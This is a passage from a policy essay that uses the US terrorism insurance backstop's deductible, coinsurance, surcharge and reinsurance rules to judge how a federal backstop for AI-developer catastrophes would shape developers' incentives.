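Suppose the insurer passes half of any expected saving to the owner through a lower premium. A precaution that reduces losses within the insurer's deductible then saves the owner 50 cents for each dollar of expected losses it prevents. A precaution that reduces losses above the deductible saves the owner only 10 cents, because the insurer saves only 20. The federal cover therefore gives the insurer less reason to reward precautions that limit very large losses.

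The law also requires insurers to offer terrorism cover whose terms, amounts and limits do not differ materially from those for other losses. An insurer can charge the owner of an unprotected tower more, but if it covers fires up to $500 million, it can't offer to cover terrorist attacks only up to $50 million. Price is often a weak signal of risk too. Recamara reports that insurers typically include 30% to 35% of terrorism cover in broader policies without charging separately for it.

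The best evidence here on whether insurers press their customers to be careful comes from cyber insurance. In a submission to the Treasury, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that this insurance has not improved security as policymakers hoped. Insurers still rely mostly on what customers report about their own systems. They have rarely used claims to enforce customers' promises, perhaps because they fear losing business or court cases. The foundation does mention that security managers find insurers' questions useful when they ask their boards for money.

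The think tank wants a federal backstop for cyber insurance, so it has a reason to stress the market's failings. But its evidence weakens the case for any AI scheme that relies on insurers to police developers. The Treasury was not paying 80% of cyber insurers' large losses, so they had more reason to check on their customers than federally reinsured insurers would.

A developer has far more control over an AI disaster than an office owner has over a terrorist attack, so the case for charging the developer directly is much stronger. If the government instead copied the programme and reinsured developers' insurers, the law would have to require those insurers to pass part of the cost on to the developers.

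Copying the programme would also leave most AI losses uncovered, because the Treasury reimburses insurers only for losses they have insured. If a developer with $300 million of cover caused a $20 billion disaster, the other $19.7 billion would be outside the scheme. The Treasury might not contribute to the $300 million either. An insurer with $20 billion of eligible premiums would have a $4 billion deductible, and a $300 million claim would be far below it.

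### Cover without a premium

Insurers charge their customers for terrorism cover, but the Treasury charges insurers nothing for reinsurance, under which the government has promised to share the worst losses. Recamara cites a Treasury estimate that insurers collected $68.3 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2023, while the dissent in the House report gives a Treasury figure of $56.7 billion for the same years.

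The insurer bears 20 cents of each dollar above its deductible, because c is 20% and p is zero in the formula for combining a share with a premium. If the Treasury charged a premium that passed half of any change in its expected cost back to the insurer, p would be 50% and the insurer would bear 60 cents.

Free cover would also give the largest subsidy to the most dangerous AI developers. In the AI example, with a 20% share above the deductible, the government's expected cost would be $192 million a year. If the developer became careless and doubled its chance of an incident, the subsidy would double to $384 million. The developer's own expected payments would also double, but it would not be charged for the government's extra cost.

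A fee would solve this only if it depended on risk. The study in Rose's amendment would have looked at fees proportional to an insurer's size and premiums, with big national companies paying the most. Such a fee would protect taxpayers and build a fund, but an insurer could not reduce it by covering safer buildings or persuading owners to protect them.

The programme's free cover is easier to defend for terrorism than it would be for AI. Insurers have little data on attacks, partly because the government keeps some of it secret, so the Treasury would struggle to set a fair price. But an AI developer makes many of the decisions that determine its own risk, so even a rough premium that was lower for developers with a tested shutdown system would reward a useful precaution.

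### Repayment by everyone

The surcharge works like a premium that customers pay after the disaster, but it doesn't depend on who was careful. In the $1.2 billion example, all eligible policyholders would share the $1.12 billion surcharge, which is about 0.36% of one year's premiums. If the Treasury charged everyone the same percentage, customers of the insurer that had the loss would pay roughly $3.6 million, and customers of other insurers would pay the remaining $1.116 billion.

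The law lets the Treasury vary the surcharge, but mostly to protect some policyholders from its cost. The Treasury Secretary must consider the effect on city rents, small businesses and rural areas, and how risk differs between types of insurance. None of these adjustments rewards an owner for installing barriers, or an insurer for requiring them.

A surcharge could have a stronger effect in AI because a few companies dominate the industry. If developers, rather than all insurance customers, had to repay 140% of the government's costs in proportion to their revenue, a developer with 30% of the industry's revenue would pay 20 cents of each extra dollar of loss directly and about 34 cents through the surcharge, or about 54 cents in total. A developer with 1% would pay only about 21 cents in total.

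This would give the largest developers a much better incentive than the surcharge gives insurers. But the incentive would depend on market share, and a small developer could cause as large a disaster as a big one. A developer that lost its customers after an incident would also escape much of the surcharge.

### A deductible based on size

Two insurers that each collect $1 billion in premiums have the same $200 million deductible, even if one covers Manhattan skyscrapers and the other warehouses in rural Nebraska. Basing the deductible on premiums is practical because the Treasury can check premiums easily and a larger insurer can usually afford a larger deductible. But an insurer that reduces its risk doesn't lower its deductible unless it also sells less insurance.

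The formula would suit AI poorly. If a developer's deductible were 20% of its previous year's revenue, a company with $25 billion in revenue would have the $5 billion deductible used in the example. A new company with $100 million in revenue would have a deductible of only $20 million, even if its model were just as dangerous. If it also owed 20% of losses above the deductible, a $20 billion incident would leave it owing about $4 billion, and it would almost certainly go bankrupt. The previous year's revenue is also a poor guide to the size of a fast-growing company. If revenue had tripled since then, the deductible would be less than 7% of current revenue.

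Companies can also manipulate a deductible based on premiums. The act lets the Treasury bring captive insurers into the programme, which could place the 20% share of losses above the deductible with the party that controls the building. But if a captive that earned $5 million in premiums covered a $1 billion loss at its parent's headquarters, its deductible would be only $1 million, and it would pay about $201 million in total, including the 20% share. An AI developer could similarly pay its own captive a low premium to get a low deductible.

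The act counts an insurer and its affiliates as one company when setting the deductible, so an insurer can't shrink its deductible by moving risky policies into a small subsidiary. It presumes control where one company owns at least 25% of another's voting shares. An AI backstop would need the same rule, and would have to count the parent's revenue or wealth when setting the deductible, even if the parent sells no insurance.

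The deductible also covers a calendar year rather than a single attack, which avoids most arguments about whether two events count as one. Under the same rule, an AI developer would pay the same for two $50 billion incidents in one year as for one $100 billion incident. The two sides might still argue about when a slow-moving failure began, but dates are easier to settle than whether two attacks had the same cause.

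However, a developer that used up its annual deductible in February would bear only 10% of any further losses for the rest of the year. Its incentive to prevent another incident would be weakest just after the first one had exposed a problem. A government could reduce this effect by restoring part of the deductible after each incident, but this would bring back some of the arguments over how many incidents there had been.

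### Insurers can reinsure their share

The act expressly allows insurers to buy private reinsurance for both the deductible and the 20% share. This reinsurance doesn't change the deductible or normally reduce the Treasury's payment. The insurer in the $1.2 billion example could reinsure its entire $400 million and still receive $800 million from the Treasury. The main restriction is that an insurer can't collect more than its total losses from its reinsurers and the Treasury combined.

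Letting insurers reinsure their 20% share makes sense for a programme meant to keep them in business, because reinsurance spreads the loss and makes victims more likely to be paid. But an insurer that does so may have no stake in the size of the loss beyond what the reinsurer charges for it. The US rule for mortgage securitisation, by contrast, forbids sponsors to hedge the credit risk they must keep.

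An AI backstop that copied the terrorism act's wording would allow the developer to pass on all of its share.

### No certified attack

Hemenway reported in September 2026 that no certified attack had ever triggered the programme. Representative Mike Flood, who sponsored the House bill, told the House in June that the programme had never had a claim. So after almost 24 years, there are no federal payments to show whether the 20% share makes insurers handle claims more carefully or encourages owners to protect their buildings.

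Other parts of the scheme are just as untested. The Treasury has never had to divide $100 billion among insurers whose combined losses exceed it, or collect the surcharge from businesses that had nothing to do with an attack. Insurers say the programme has cost taxpayers virtually nothing. That is true so far, mainly because no attack has met the conditions for payment, so it isn't evidence that the terms would work well after one that did.

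A backstop for losses that happen once in several decades will usually look unused, so the lack of claims does not prove that the programme is unnecessary, although critics sometimes suggest otherwise. An AI backstop would usually look unused too. If a government waited for experience before correcting a bad incentive, that experience might come from a catastrophe.

### A programme built to keep cover available

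Supporters can reply that the programme was never meant to achieve the goal it is criticised for missing. The 2002 act's first stated purpose is to keep terrorism insurance available and affordable.

The programme seems to have done this. Recamara estimates that roughly 60% to 80% of businesses have terrorism cover, depending on the measure. Congress briefly let the backstop lapse at the end of 2014. According to the Office of Senator Crapo's *Crapo joins bipartisan group of lawmakers to introduce legislation*, exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators then took effect automatically and made cover effectively unavailable. That account comes from supporters of the renewal, and a brief lapse can't show what insurers would do if they knew the backstop had ended permanently. Still, the episode suggests that insurers continue to depend on federal help.

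A terrorism programme arguably should not reward every precaution. In a 2005 paper, the economists Darius Lakdawalla and George Zanjani pointed out that protecting one building may lead terrorists to attack another. Because some of the owner's gain is someone else's loss, owners may spend more on protection than is best for society, and subsidised insurance can help by reducing that spending. The Congressional Budget Office has raised the more familiar worry that subsidised cover gives owners too little reason to reduce their risk. Which effect is larger probably depends on the precaution. Concrete barriers may send an attacker elsewhere, while better fire escapes save lives without endangering anyone else.

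Only part of this argument applies to AI. If one developer makes its model harder to misuse, some criminals will switch to a competitor's model, so society gains less than one would estimate from the developer's own figures. But a system that shuts down a faulty model within hours does not move the damage to another company. Precaution B is therefore more like the fire escape, and a government has no reason to discourage it.

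A government could still decide that its main aim for AI is also to keep insurance available. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies takes roughly this view of cyber risk. It argues that AI tools for finding software flaws have made it more likely that many customers will suffer losses at once. It also thinks that most cyberattacks on American companies would not qualify as terrorism, so it wants a separate federal reinsurance scheme with a trigger, a retention, coinsurance, a limit and recoupment.

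That scheme would help insurers sell larger policies, which many businesses need. But insurers would bear the coinsurance, as they do in the terrorism programme. A software company whose faulty code let an attack spread would pay a share only if somebody sued it successfully or its own insurer charged it more.
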